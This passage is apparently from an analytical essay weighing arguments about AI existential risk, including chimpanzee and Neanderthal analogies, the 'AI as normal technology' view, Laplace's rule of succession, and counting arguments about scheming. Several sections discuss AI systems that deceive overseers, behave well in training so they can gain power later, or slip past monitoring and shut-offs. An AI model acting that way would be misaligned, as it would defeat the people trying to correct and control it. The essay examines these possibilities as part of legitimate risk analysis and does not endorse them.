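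The strength of this reason to seek power depends on how hard power is to get. Grace wants some good romance in her life, and more power would help a little, but taking over the universe would be an absurdly difficult way to get it. She thinks the same holds for nearly every human goal. A takeover might be easier for an AI system, but people who predict one have to argue that it would be so much easier that this absurd plan becomes the system's best option. Many systems may also have short-term goals, or follow learned habits that are useful in familiar situations without searching for new ways to get what they want.

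Zador and LeCun's argument also assumes that an AI system will have the goals "we set". The absence of evolved instincts is very reassuring if people can reliably give the system the goals they intend. Otherwise, it means only that the system's goals won't resemble an ape's. We can't learn from the fate of the chimpanzees whether people can do this, because humans got their goals in a different way from AI systems.

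### Losing control and dying out

Wild chimpanzees have lost control of their future, but they still exist. If the comparison were exact, humans would survive in smaller numbers on whatever land the AI systems left them. That would be an existential catastrophe under the definition used so far, because people would never recover control. It usually wouldn't be one under the narrower definition in the 2023 forecasting study, unless the population or the economy collapsed almost completely. Someone who cites chimpanzees to support a forecast of extinction therefore needs a further argument.

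Neanderthals look like a better precedent for extinction than chimpanzees. They hunted many of the same animals as modern humans and lived in many of the same places, while chimpanzees ate fruit in forests that most humans had little use for until recently. Ecologists expect two species to have more trouble living together when they need the same scarce things. By this standard, the risk to humans depends on how much their needs overlap with those of AI systems, which we can't infer from a large gap in ability. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* offers some hope here, since machines don't need oxygen or organic food and might leave to mine the outer planets. However, they would still need energy and materials, and the existing power stations are on Earth.

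### Bees, horses and Jane Goodall

Humans live alongside many species without wiping them out. They could probably exterminate honeybees, but they need them for pollination. Swimmers avoid jellyfish, and few people think about plankton. Animals that could hurt each other also sometimes cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, possibly because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the monkeys. An optimist can add that greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as destruction, so a more capable agent has no obvious reason to choose destruction more often.

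Mutually useful relationships between species last as long as they suit the stronger side. Americans depended on horses until engines replaced them, and the number of horses and mules in the United States then fell from over 20 million around 1920 to about 3 million by 1960. People expect a superintelligence to do nearly all intellectual work better than humans, so it's hard to say what we could offer it that would be as useful as the pollination bees provide us. Indifference can also be dangerous to the weaker side, as when people clear rainforest without thinking about the animals that live there.

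A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* brings in game theory. In the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals compete for something worth $V$. Hawks fight for it and doves give way, and losing a fight costs $C$. If $C$ is greater than $V$, the stable share of hawks in the population is

$$\frac{V}{C}.$$

When the winner gains 2 and an injured animal loses 10, only 20% are hawks, which may be why stags often give way without a fight. In the model, both sides are assumed to be equally able to hurt each other. If one side becomes so capable that it loses almost nothing by fighting, it no longer has that reason for restraint. So greater ability can change the balance between fighting and avoiding a fight, at least when the weaker side can no longer retaliate.

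In Butler's comparison with horses and dogs, humans survive, but in an unsettling way. Ecologists estimate that livestock make up about 60% of the weight of all mammals on Earth, humans about 36% and wild mammals only 4%. By that measure, domestication has been a great success. A pet cat may well live better than a wild one, but most livestock live short lives that end in slaughter. Humans kept like pets might be healthy and content, but they would have lost control for good unless their keepers chose to give it back.

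Some humans value chimpanzees for their own sake, and a superintelligence might similarly come to care about people. Jane Goodall spent decades studying and defending chimpanzees, and in 2015 the US National Institutes of Health decided to stop supporting biomedical research on them. But Goodall's intelligence doesn't explain her concern, since most equally intelligent mathematicians don't become conservationists. Someone who accepts Zador and LeCun's view that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate should also accept that it doesn't bring kindness. Carlsmith, who would like people to approach AI with more wonder and less fear, makes a related point with the example of Timothy Treadwell, an activist who loved grizzly bears and lived among them for thirteen summers. His love for the bears didn't protect him, and in 2003 one of them killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

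Corporations are another possible comparison. Grace takes the standard argument for AI risk and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations can do far more than any individual, pursue goals that differ from most people's, and seek power. They cause harm, but they haven't taken control of the future from humanity. Carlsmith answers that corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. That seems right, and it makes their record weaker evidence about organisations that wouldn't need people.

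### How many cases are there?

Someone could list thousands of species that humans have harmed, and present this as thousands of cases in which the more capable agent prevailed. But all of them involve the same agent. If humans had been unusually aggressive, or had simply been lucky, the whole list would reflect it. Statisticians have a standard way of discounting cases that depend on each other. With $n$ cases and an average correlation of $\rho$ between any two of them, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative about the average is

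$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between cases is 0.5, a figure used only for illustration, 1,000 cases are equivalent to just under 2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that number above 2. By counting more extinct animals, we learn more about what humans do to other species but very little about what a different kind of agent would do.

The same discount applies to the optimist's list of bees, jellyfish and plankton, since most of those examples also involve humans. The result of counting species also depends on which pairs we include. Harm is rare if we count every pair of species that has ever lived together, but normal if we count only humans and the large animals that lived outside Africa when humans arrived. Neither fraction can be used as the probability of harm from AI, and nor can their average.

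It makes more sense to ask which features affected the outcome in each case and whether they would also be present between people and AI systems. Overlapping needs seem to have mattered, as did the weaker side's inability to retaliate, provide anything valuable, or influence what the stronger side wanted. People have a chance to influence what AI systems want, which is the best reason to expect their case to go differently.

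Ngo uses another comparison, from Russell, to show how much this establishes. Suppose humanity learned from a message from space that aliens would land within the next century. People might doubt that the message was genuine or that the aliens were hostile, but they would clearly have reason to prepare. Carlsmith points out that people get to build AI themselves, unlike the aliens, which is a large advantage. But nobody who heard the message would assume that humans would stay in charge simply because they always had been.

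The comparison with chimpanzees justifies only limited doubt that humans will stay in control. Humans control the Earth because they are better than other animals at certain things, so their past control isn't a reason to expect them to keep it once something else is better at those things. A sceptic needs a different reason, such as people's ability to choose AI systems' goals or to withhold power from them. Someone who puts the risk at 20% or 90% also needs evidence beyond this comparison, because the probability depends on how often training would produce dangerous goals and how often people would fail to correct them. Carlsmith uses the comparison only as background, and his estimate comes from the six steps that follow it.

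## When past normality is evidence about the future

Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, including many that frightened people at the time. Sceptics often start from this record, as they did in the 2023 forecasting study. They rely on a presumption of normality, the default assumption that the future will resemble the past unless strong evidence shows otherwise.

The presumption of normality has support beyond the fact that we have survived so far. People who confidently predicted disaster have usually been wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but food production grew faster than the population. A long argument about the future can fail at any step, and it can't account for considerations that nobody has thought of yet. Societies also react when a technology starts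 to hurt people, so a forecast can be right about the technology but wrong about the harm it will do. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the 19th century, until Congress introduced inspections and licences for engineers.

### Slow adoption and human control

The most developed version of this position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal because they see it as a tool people can and should keep under control, and think patterns from earlier technologies apply to it "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". The label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In a follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding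 AI as normal technology*, they call their framework a historically grounded default.

They also explain why they expect AI to follow the old patterns. A new AI method changes the world only after someone turns it into a product, people start using it, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each step takes time. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first generating station, because the large gains came only when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

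Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because their developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas the program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself.

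Slow adoption gives people time, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to use it to stay in control of AI. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but think that audits, limits on access, automatic shut-offs and monitoring by simpler AI systems can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power. They also expect companies to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before letting it run a factory.

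This trial period works well against a system that misunderstands its instructions, but less well against one that understands them, has other goals, and complies until it has enough power to pursue those goals. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can detect it by examining a system's internals and using other AI systems, and that a deceptive system would still face other defences outside the laboratory. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but they are claims about how well new methods will work, and the history of electricity gives them little support.

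#### The 2026 restatement

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI is normal. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs, since economic growth was average and employment was rising even in occupations that had seemed vulnerable. But he disagreed with them about safety, because AI systems develop dangerous abilities that their developers don't foresee.

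They replied the same month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that their argument about slow adoption covers effects on the economy but not misuse, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse relies on defenders keeping up with attackers. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and although attackers could download them freely, the programs became mainly a tool for defence. However, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites before defenders caught up with the internet's early dangers.

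Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly by default. They want heavy investment in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they call the US government's record on this underwhelming. So the normal outcome they hope for on misuse depends partly on work that hasn't been done. This also matters for loss of control, because an AI system acting against its developers would be more like an attacker than a cautious adopter such as a hospital, so slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't restrain it much.

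#### How far the framework reaches

The list in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* shows that they were still applying the framework in the summer of 2026, for instance to argue that AI won't replace software engineers. But the framework covers less than many sceptics need. It describes a world with advanced AI but without superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined. They say they don't know what comes after that world, and compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who couldn't usefully have predicted electricity. In a note in the 2025 guide, they admit that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. They still think that most limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design.

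They doubt superintelligence because they think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, not with people alone. Anything that makes AI more capable also makes its users more capable. The weak point is chess, where, as they acknowledge, a human working with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. If chess is typical, "people with AI" will mean people who accept whatever the AI recommends. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, because it rewards very fast calculation and most tasks don't. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Making such predictions helps the sceptic, since people can check them without waiting for a catastrophe.

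Narayanan and Kapoor don't turn the presumption into a low probability. They argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024, and again in the 2025 essay, that an estimate needs either a set of similar past events, as car insurers have, or a precise model, as poker players have, and that neither exists for AI risk. They can consistently hold this view and still use earlier technologies to predict how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But if no reference class is good enough to support a 20% risk of catastrophe, none can support 0.1% either.

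### Turning a record into a probability

Many sceptics do want a number, and the standard way to get one from an unbroken record is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 18th century. Suppose an event has the same unknown probability $p$ in every trial, and that before the first trial every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After $n$ trials in which the event never happens, high values of $p$ have become much less plausible. The probability that it happens in the next trial is the average of $p$ over what remains:

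$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

The probability that it happens at least once in the next $m$ trials is

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

*Homo sapiens* has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If each year is a trial and the event is human extinction, the probability of extinction during the 74 years from 2026 to 2100 is

$$\frac{74}{300{,}000+74+1} \approx 0.025\%.$$

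This figure is for extinction from any cause. The median sceptic in the 2023 study gave a figure about five times as high for AI alone, though for a slightly broader kind of catastrophe. Even those sceptics didn't base their forecasts on the historical record alone.

If an event has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that it will happen in the next trial. Let each trial be the arrival among humans of an agent far more capable than they are. No such agent has arrived, so $s$ and $n$ are both 0, and the rule gives a probability of one half that the event will happen at the first arrival. Other choices of trial give other answers.

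| What counts as a trial | Trials | Extinctions | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A year of human history (risk over the next 74 years) | 300,000 | 0 | 0.025% |
| A major invention since farming began (risk from the next one) | about 100 | 0 | 1% |
| A year since the first nuclear explosion (risk over the next 74 years) | 81 | 0 | 47% |
| The arrival of a far more capable agent (risk from the next one) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
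| The same, counting modern humans reaching the Neanderthals | 1 | 1 | 67% |

Every row of the table uses the same formula, and the facts are undisputed apart from the rough count of inventions and, in the last row, the case of the Neanderthals. Yet the results range from one in 4,000 to two in three. The choice of what to count matters most, and anyone who presents one of these results as "the base rate" has already made it.

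The nuclear row shows how the rule can mislead when the record is short. Hardly anyone thinks there is a 47% chance that humanity will be extinct by 2100. That figure comes mostly from the rule's starting assumption that an annual risk of 90% is as plausible as one of 0.001%. The evidence from 300,000 trials outweighs that assumption, but the evidence from 81 only partly does, and with no trials the answer depends entirely on the assumption. The 50% therefore isn't evidence that a superintelligence would be dangerous. Whether ignorance can justify such a figure at all is a separate question.

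The length of a trial also matters more when the record is short. Dividing 300,000 years into periods of 74 years gives about 4,054 trials and a risk of 1 in 4,056, again about 0.025%. The nuclear age contains only one complete period of 74 years, so using trials of that length lowers the estimate from 47% to 33%.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compares a range of classes more systematically. The starting probabilities run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for artificial general intelligence causing human extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control. Freitas Groff concludes that concern about AI doesn't rest on speculation alone, but that most reference classes don't support a 50% chance of doom. The distinction between losing control and dying out matters here because a sceptic who cites humanity's long survival is usually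 talking only about extinction.

Choosing one class and ignoring the rest is hard to justify for anyone who isn't certain which is right. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that AI belongs with ordinary years, at 0.025%, and thinks that otherwise the risk would be 10%. The combined risk is

$$0.95 \times 0.025\% + 0.05 \times 10\% \approx 0.52\%.$$

This is about 21 times the sceptic's original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance of having chosen the wrong class. Both inputs are invented, and the same arithmetic lowers the estimate of a concerned person who admits that AI may be just another technology. But justifying a forecast as low as 0.025% requires both a long record and near certainty about the class.

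### Three weaknesses in the record

Nobody can look back on their own extinction. Suppose 1,024 inhabited worlds each invent ten technologies in turn, and each technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone on that world. On average, one world survives all ten. Its historians will correctly write that people have always worried about new technology and that it has never destroyed them, but their next invention still has a 50% chance of killing them.

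This effect, survivorship bias, weakens the record without making it worthless, because it hides only disasters that left no one to record them. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, people should also remember many that killed a third or half of humanity, and they don't. A high risk throughout human history would also make the length of the record very surprising. At an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 300,000 years is below 1 in $10^{130}$, so nearly everyone who ever looked back would have seen a much shorter past. Philosophers disagree about how to reason from such facts. Survivorship is a bigger problem for recent dangers. Eighty-one years without a nuclear war between great powers could reflect low risk or good luck, and finding out which requires studying close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

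A more serious weakness is that a base rate is reliable only while its causes stay the same. An insurer with a century of records from a river valley can estimate the chance of a flood next year. If somebody then builds a dam upstream, those records are no longer enough to estimate the risk. Floods may become rarer, or a single one may become far worse, and the insurer has to study the dam to find out. Humanity's 300,000 years of survival are mostly evidence about how often asteroids, volcanoes and diseases wipe out a widespread and adaptable species, and provide very little information about what happens when people build something more capable than themselves.

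The record also contains less normality than it seems to. People alive today are used to an economy that grows by around 3% a year, but growth at that rate can't have lasted even a thousand years. The world now produces roughly \$110 trillion worth of goods and services annually. Working backwards at 3% a year, everyone alive in 1026 would together have produced

$$\frac{\$110 \text{ trillion}}{1.03^{1000}} \approx \$16.$$

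For nearly all of human history, economic growth must have been far slower than it is today, and it can't continue at today's rate for very long. After 8,200 years at only 2% a year, the economy would have grown by a factor of more than $10^{70}$, which is larger than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays the sceptics in the 2023 study had to read, uses this kind of calculation to argue that the present is already an unusual time. Someone in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous three would have been badly wrong.

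This is a good argument against assuming that big changes don't happen, but sceptics can accept it without changing their position. Industrialisation took many decades, and people adapted to it and ended up richer and longer-lived. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of normal includes changes of this size. The history of growth shows that one long pattern broke, but not that human control over the world is likely to end as well.

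### Uranium before the reactor

In May 1940, *Scientific American* published "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", an article by J. Harrington reassuring readers about nuclear fission, because people had begun to fear that uranium experiments at Columbia University might blow up New York. Anders Sandberg, who researches existential risk, found the article so apt that he checked that it wasn't a modern forgery before retelling the story in a blog post, *Don't Worry*.

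When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. What matters is how many new splits each one causes on average. Call that number $k$. If 1,000 atoms split at the start, then 50 generations later the number splitting is

$$1000 \times k^{50}.$$

With $k = 0.9$ this is about 5, and the reaction is dying out. With $k = 1.1$ it is about 117,000, and the reaction is growing fast.

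French physicists had tested a large mass of uranium under water and found that the reaction died out. According to the article, the neutrons were moving too fast to split many more atoms. The physicists cautioned that this might be true only under their experimental conditions, but the article reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general.

The experiment was sound, and it fitted everything people knew about uranium in nature. But engineers could change the conditions. They could build reactors by slowing the neutrons with another material, called a moderator, and bombs by using a material such as plutonium, which fast neutrons split easily. The first reactor sustained a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945.

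Sandberg draws a general lesson. Solid evidence that something doesn't happen under known conditions can't simply be extended to other conditions. He says that for such an argument to work, one of these must hold:

- nobody can change the conditions;
- the result changes smoothly, so that people can extrapolate it to the new conditions;
- the thing that is impossible is relevant to the risk.

The first two look like alternatives. Both failed for uranium, because people changed the conditions and a modest change in $k$ reversed the outcome. The last seems more like a requirement that every such argument must meet. Sandberg's example is the claim that AI systems will always make things up. Even if that is true, it doesn't follow that they are safe, because people also make things up and can be very dangerous.

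Sandberg compares the 1940 article to the argument that AI systems are too unreliable to improve themselves or carry out harmful plans, so any chain reaction of improvement will die out. Developers are deliberately trying to make AI systems more reliable, so the conditions are certainly changing. The two camps dispute whether the result changes smoothly. Narayanan and Kapoor think it does, because adoption happens in many small steps. Their concession about attackers fits Sandberg's last condition, because even if companies adopt AI slowly, that may be irrelevant to an attacker who doesn't need them to adopt anything.

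Sandberg chose this case because the reassurance failed, so it shows that this kind of reassurance can fail, not that it usually does. His post also mentions a fear that turned out to be groundless. Physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might set off fusion in the atmosphere and burn up the planet. A 1946 Los Alamos report addressed the danger by calculating how a reaction in the air would gain and lose energy, not by arguing that the sky had never caught fire. It found that the reaction would lose energy too quickly to spread.

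### Every failed prophecy was an exception

Sceptics can fairly reply that people who predicted the end of the world have always had a reason why the usual record didn't apply to their prediction. They said that the population had never been so large, or that weapons had never been so powerful, and some of these reasons were true. If nearly every failed prediction came with the claim that "this time is different", hearing it again is almost no evidence that a prediction is right, because false predictions include that claim about as often as a true one would.

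The sceptic can also turn Laplace's rule around. Anyone can describe a new thing so narrowly that it has no precedent, and the rule will then give it a 50% chance of killing everyone. If people had done this separately for each of a hundred major inventions, they would have put the chance of surviving all of them at

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{100} \approx 8 \times 10^{-31}.$$

Humanity survived its earlier unprecedented inventions, so "it has no precedent" is a very poor rule for assigning a 50% chance of doom. Survivorship bias doesn't justify the rule, since most of these inventions plainly never came close to killing everyone.

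Sandberg works on such risks, but some of his other points also support the sceptics. In an older post on the same blog, he notes that campaigners for nuclear disarmament commonly claimed a nuclear war would end humanity, when the likely outcome was millions or billions of deaths rather than extinction. He warns that people who look for signs of the disaster that most concerns them will find them. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was weak evidence that very powerful AI might come one day, but someone expecting catastrophe could have taken it as a sign that the catastrophe had begun.

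These replies justify ignoring a bare claim that AI is an exception, but not a specific account of what has changed. A physicist who said in 1940 that uranium was about to become dangerous would have sounded like the novelists who had been writing about exploding planets since the start of the century. You could tell them apart by asking whether anyone could slow the neutrons down. Sandberg remarks that informed people enjoy making fun of those who believe old stories, but that engineers sometimes make the stories come true.

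### Which side gets the default?

Some people who take the danger of AI seriously also presume normality. Karnofsky, for example, argued in 2023 that humanity might avoid catastrophe without doing anything especially impressive. He wrote that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default on priors, and that the burden of proof was on people who thought otherwise.

One reader agreed about the default but did not think it was a strong one. People who introduce revolutionary technologies have almost never shown much foresight about the long-term effects. Social media companies made little effort to keep their products from making society worse, and the food industry did little about obesity. The reader thought that nobody has ever really controlled technological progress. If so, a good future with AI would require people to avoid an accident and also to start solving coordination problems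 they have never solved before.

Karnofsky and the reader use the same history but judge it by different outcomes. Humanity survived social media, which supports Karnofsky if the question is whether people will be alive. But people also failed to steer it, which supports the reader if the question is whether they will be in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that regulation has worked much better for transport than for social media because everyone can see a plane crash and investigators can usually find its cause, whereas researchers still argue about what social media has done to people. So the claim that societies adapt is most convincing for harms that are visible and easy to trace. The reader added that priors give neither side much support, and that evidence about how hard AI systems are to control should count for much more.

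Another essay, *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, tries to reverse the presumption completely. It derives ruin from five "axioms": AI gets better and never worse, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, resources are finite, and people can't stop an AI more intelligent than they are. It argues that if all five are straightforwardly true, AI risk is the ordinary claim and safety is the extreme one.

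Commenters disputed both the axioms and the conclusion. One pointed out that people only buy AI products that do roughly what they want, so developers already know something about alignment. That knowledge might improve along with capability, unless superintelligence appears suddenly. Another noted that "AI gets better" doesn't imply that it soon surpasses humans, and that everyone who believes a conclusion thinks it follows naturally from the evidence, so thinking this doesn't make a claim ordinary.

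The second commenter seems right. The axiom that nobody can stop a more intelligent AI also comes very close to assuming what the essay sets out to prove, and a sceptic who trusts in human control would reject it. The same commenter gave a different reason for calling the claim ordinary, that most people already believe AI is dangerous. But popular opinion only determines which view sounds strange in conversation. Anyone who wants to reverse the presumption of normality has to explain why the old record no longer applies, not just call the new claim normal.

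### Testing whether the presumption applies

Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that someone who understands what makes the sun rise, and sees that nothing is about to interfere with it, should be far more confident than the rule implies. We can test the presumption of normality in the same way, by identifying the mechanism that kept past outcomes normal and asking whether the new agent would leave it in place.

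Uranium didn't normally sustain a chain reaction because too few neutrons caused further splits, and engineers could change that. AI's effect on employment over the next few years is limited partly by how long organisations take to change how they work. Present AI systems don't remove that limit, so the presumption that past patterns will continue deserves considerable weight there. Survival alongside a superintelligence depends on several mechanisms, some of which are more likely to keep working than others.

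| What kept past outcomes normal | Would a superintelligence leave it in place? |
|---|---|
| Natural disasters big enough to kill everyone are rare | Yes, but this doesn't limit what an AI system does |
| Machines stop working when people stop running them | Only for as long as it needs people for power, repairs and materials |
| Organisations adopt new tools slowly | For most businesses, probably; an AI system acting on its own needn't wait for them |
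| Small failures come first, and people learn from them | Only if weaker systems fail in similar ways and stronger ones can't hide their failures |
| No other agent can out-plan humans | No, by definition |

The last row isn't decisive, because the others might be enough. A sceptic can argue that a superintelligence would depend on human workers for decades, or that its predecessors would fail in small and instructive ways. These are specific claims about AI that people can investigate, and a sceptic who makes them can no longer rest the case on 300,000 years of survival. Likewise, if people concerned about AI can't say which mechanism a new system removes, they have given no reason to set that record aside, however impressive the system is.

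People can also apply the test too quickly, because a mechanism may continue in name after it has stopped working. When machines took over physical labour, people kept control by doing the thinking, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to keep it by supervising AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives handing most or all of a company's big decisions to AI systems. Those executives would still formally be in charge. But their companies would be evidence of human control only if the executives could recognise and reverse a bad decision, which may be hard for managers who have stopped making decisions.

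## Whether ignorance justifies a high starting probability

Some people who doubt that history is a guide to superintelligence go further and say that nobody can predict what will happen once one exists. They argue that there is then no particular reason to expect survival, so its probability should be put no higher than 50% until somebody learns enough to justify a different estimate. A sceptic who accepts even odds needs far stronger evidence of safety than one who starts with a 1% probability of catastrophe.

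Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, has noticed people starting from both high and low probabilities of AI catastrophe. Very worried people sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone. They seem to start with a high probability and need evidence to lower it. Garfinkel starts with a low probability and wants arguments to raise it, but he thinks it is very unclear how anyone should set the starting point.

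### Even odds between which possibilities?

The principle of indifference is the rule that each of $n$ possibilities gets a probability of $1/n$ when nothing favours one over another. It works for a die because the manufacturer made each face come up equally often. When the rule is applied to the future, the probability depends on how many possibilities somebody divides the future into.

| Possibilities that get equal probability | Probability of extinction |
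|---|---:|
| Humanity survives, or it doesn't | 50% |
| Extinction; survival without control; control shared with AI; full human control | 25% |
| Every number of survivors from zero to ten billion | about 1 in 10 billion |
| Life or death for each of eight billion people separately | below 1 in $10^{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ |
| Every possible arrangement of the Earth's atoms | almost 100% |

Hardly anyone would accept the last three rows, but they follow the same rule as the first. The first row's split between happening and not happening can be applied to any event, so it is less neutral than its brevity suggests. If each of the four futures in the second row got even odds this way, their probabilities would add up to 200%, although only one of them can happen. The second row also gives existential catastrophe a higher probability than extinction, because existential catastrophe includes survival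 without control if that is permanent. Its probability is then 50%, as in the first row.

In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, the philosopher Aron Vallinder describes the same problem with an urn of marbles whose colours you don't know. If you divide the possibilities into black and not black, the probability that the next marble is black is 1/2. If you use the eleven basic English colour words instead, it is 1/11.

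Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to the most fundamental variables, the ones that explain the others. For AI, these might include how training shapes a system's goals and how quickly institutions notice trouble. But someone who knows which variables are fundamental already has a theory of how AI develops, so their probability no longer comes from ignorance alone.

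Ignorance can also produce low figures. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates considers conditional probabilities that are uncertain across several orders of magnitude, and gets a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, with a better than even chance that the risk is below 3%. For example, suppose a person finds three values for the risk equally plausible: 0.1%, 1% and 40%. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the right value is 1% or less, but the average of the three is 13.7%. She should use the average as her probability of catastrophe, though "probably 1% or less" also describes her beliefs accurately and sounds far more reassuring.

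Garfinkel thinks that when people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, giving it a probability of something like 10% can be reasonable. If a full understanding would move that figure to nearly 0% or nearly 100%, there must be about a 90% chance that it would move down. Climate researchers have gained some of that understanding from tested models and past temperature changes. Researchers studying misaligned AI have had much less to work with, and their worry has stayed closer to where it began. Garfinkel doesn't call this irrational, since a clearer understanding might also have made them more worried. But AI may rank high among existential risks partly because it is hard to analyse.

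### Counting the goals an AI could have

The counting argument bases a high probability of catastrophe on the range of goals a capable agent could have. According to the argument, very few of these goals involve keeping humans alive and in charge, and an agent with any of the others might use up what people need. So without a specific reason to expect training to produce one of the few safe goals, people should expect it to produce an unsafe one.

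One defender of this reasoning argued that it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that AI will be fine by default. The defender compared that claim to a detailed picture said to show the surface of the most distant Earth-sized planet in the galaxy. You can be confident that the picture is wrong, because it is one of countless possible surfaces. The other person in the exchange replied that nobody understands goals well enough to say that all but a tiny region of them lead to disaster. The comparison also makes the safe outcome look more specific than it is. A picture specifies thousands of details, whereas "the AI leaves people in control" is much less specific, perhaps closer to "the planet has mountains".

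Joe Carlsmith discusses a more precise version in his report *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal would give a system a reason to do this, while a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to score well in training. So there are "more" schemers that score well. Carlsmith puts more trust in a vaguer version, which he admits is not especially principled. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid it.

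#### The objection from networks that learn

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. A network could memorise its training examples and do anything on new ones, and there are far more ways to do that than to learn the real pattern. By this reasoning, a trained network should almost certainly fail on new examples.

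In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, and the network saw only 992 problems in training. The number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. On average, one of these functions would answer only about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, which is no better than guessing. Yet the network learned to add numbers it hadn't seen.

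Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that fail on new examples by rewarding bad answers on a separate set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data but close to chance on new data, and they were often quite similar internally to networks that worked. Ordinary training produced a network with 98.5% accuracy on new data, so it doesn't choose at random from all the networks that fit the training data. Even if most possible networks have some property, it doesn't follow that a trained network will probably have it.

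Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. The addition example can't justify a figure that low. Refuting an argument for scheming only returns people to whatever they believed before they heard it, and someone who rejects the principle of indifference can't use it to call scheming improbable either. Belrose and Pope also briefly offer some positive reasons. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. That is the right kind of evidence, but it needs much more support to justify a probability as low as 0.1%. Scheming is also only one route to catastrophe, so even a correct figure for it wouldn't measure the whole risk.

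#### Weighting the count

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a network were a string of 100 bits. A simple rule might need only 20 of them, and the other 80 could take any value without changing what the network does. The number of strings that follow the simple rule would be

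$$2^{80} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{24},$$

while a rule that needed all 100 bits would have only one. Addition is much simpler than a long list of memorised sums followed by nonsense, so counting settings instead of functions correctly predicts that networks can learn to add.

This lets the counting argument avoid the parody, but its conclusion now depends mostly on the weights. Another commenter illustrated this with a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Nearly all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, yet people can be very confident that it comes up heads about 60% of the time. A defender replied that goals people wouldn't want still dominate under every reasonable weighting he had tried. The commenter then asked why the same argument wouldn't rule out things AI systems already do, such as following instructions in languages that their instruction training didn't cover.

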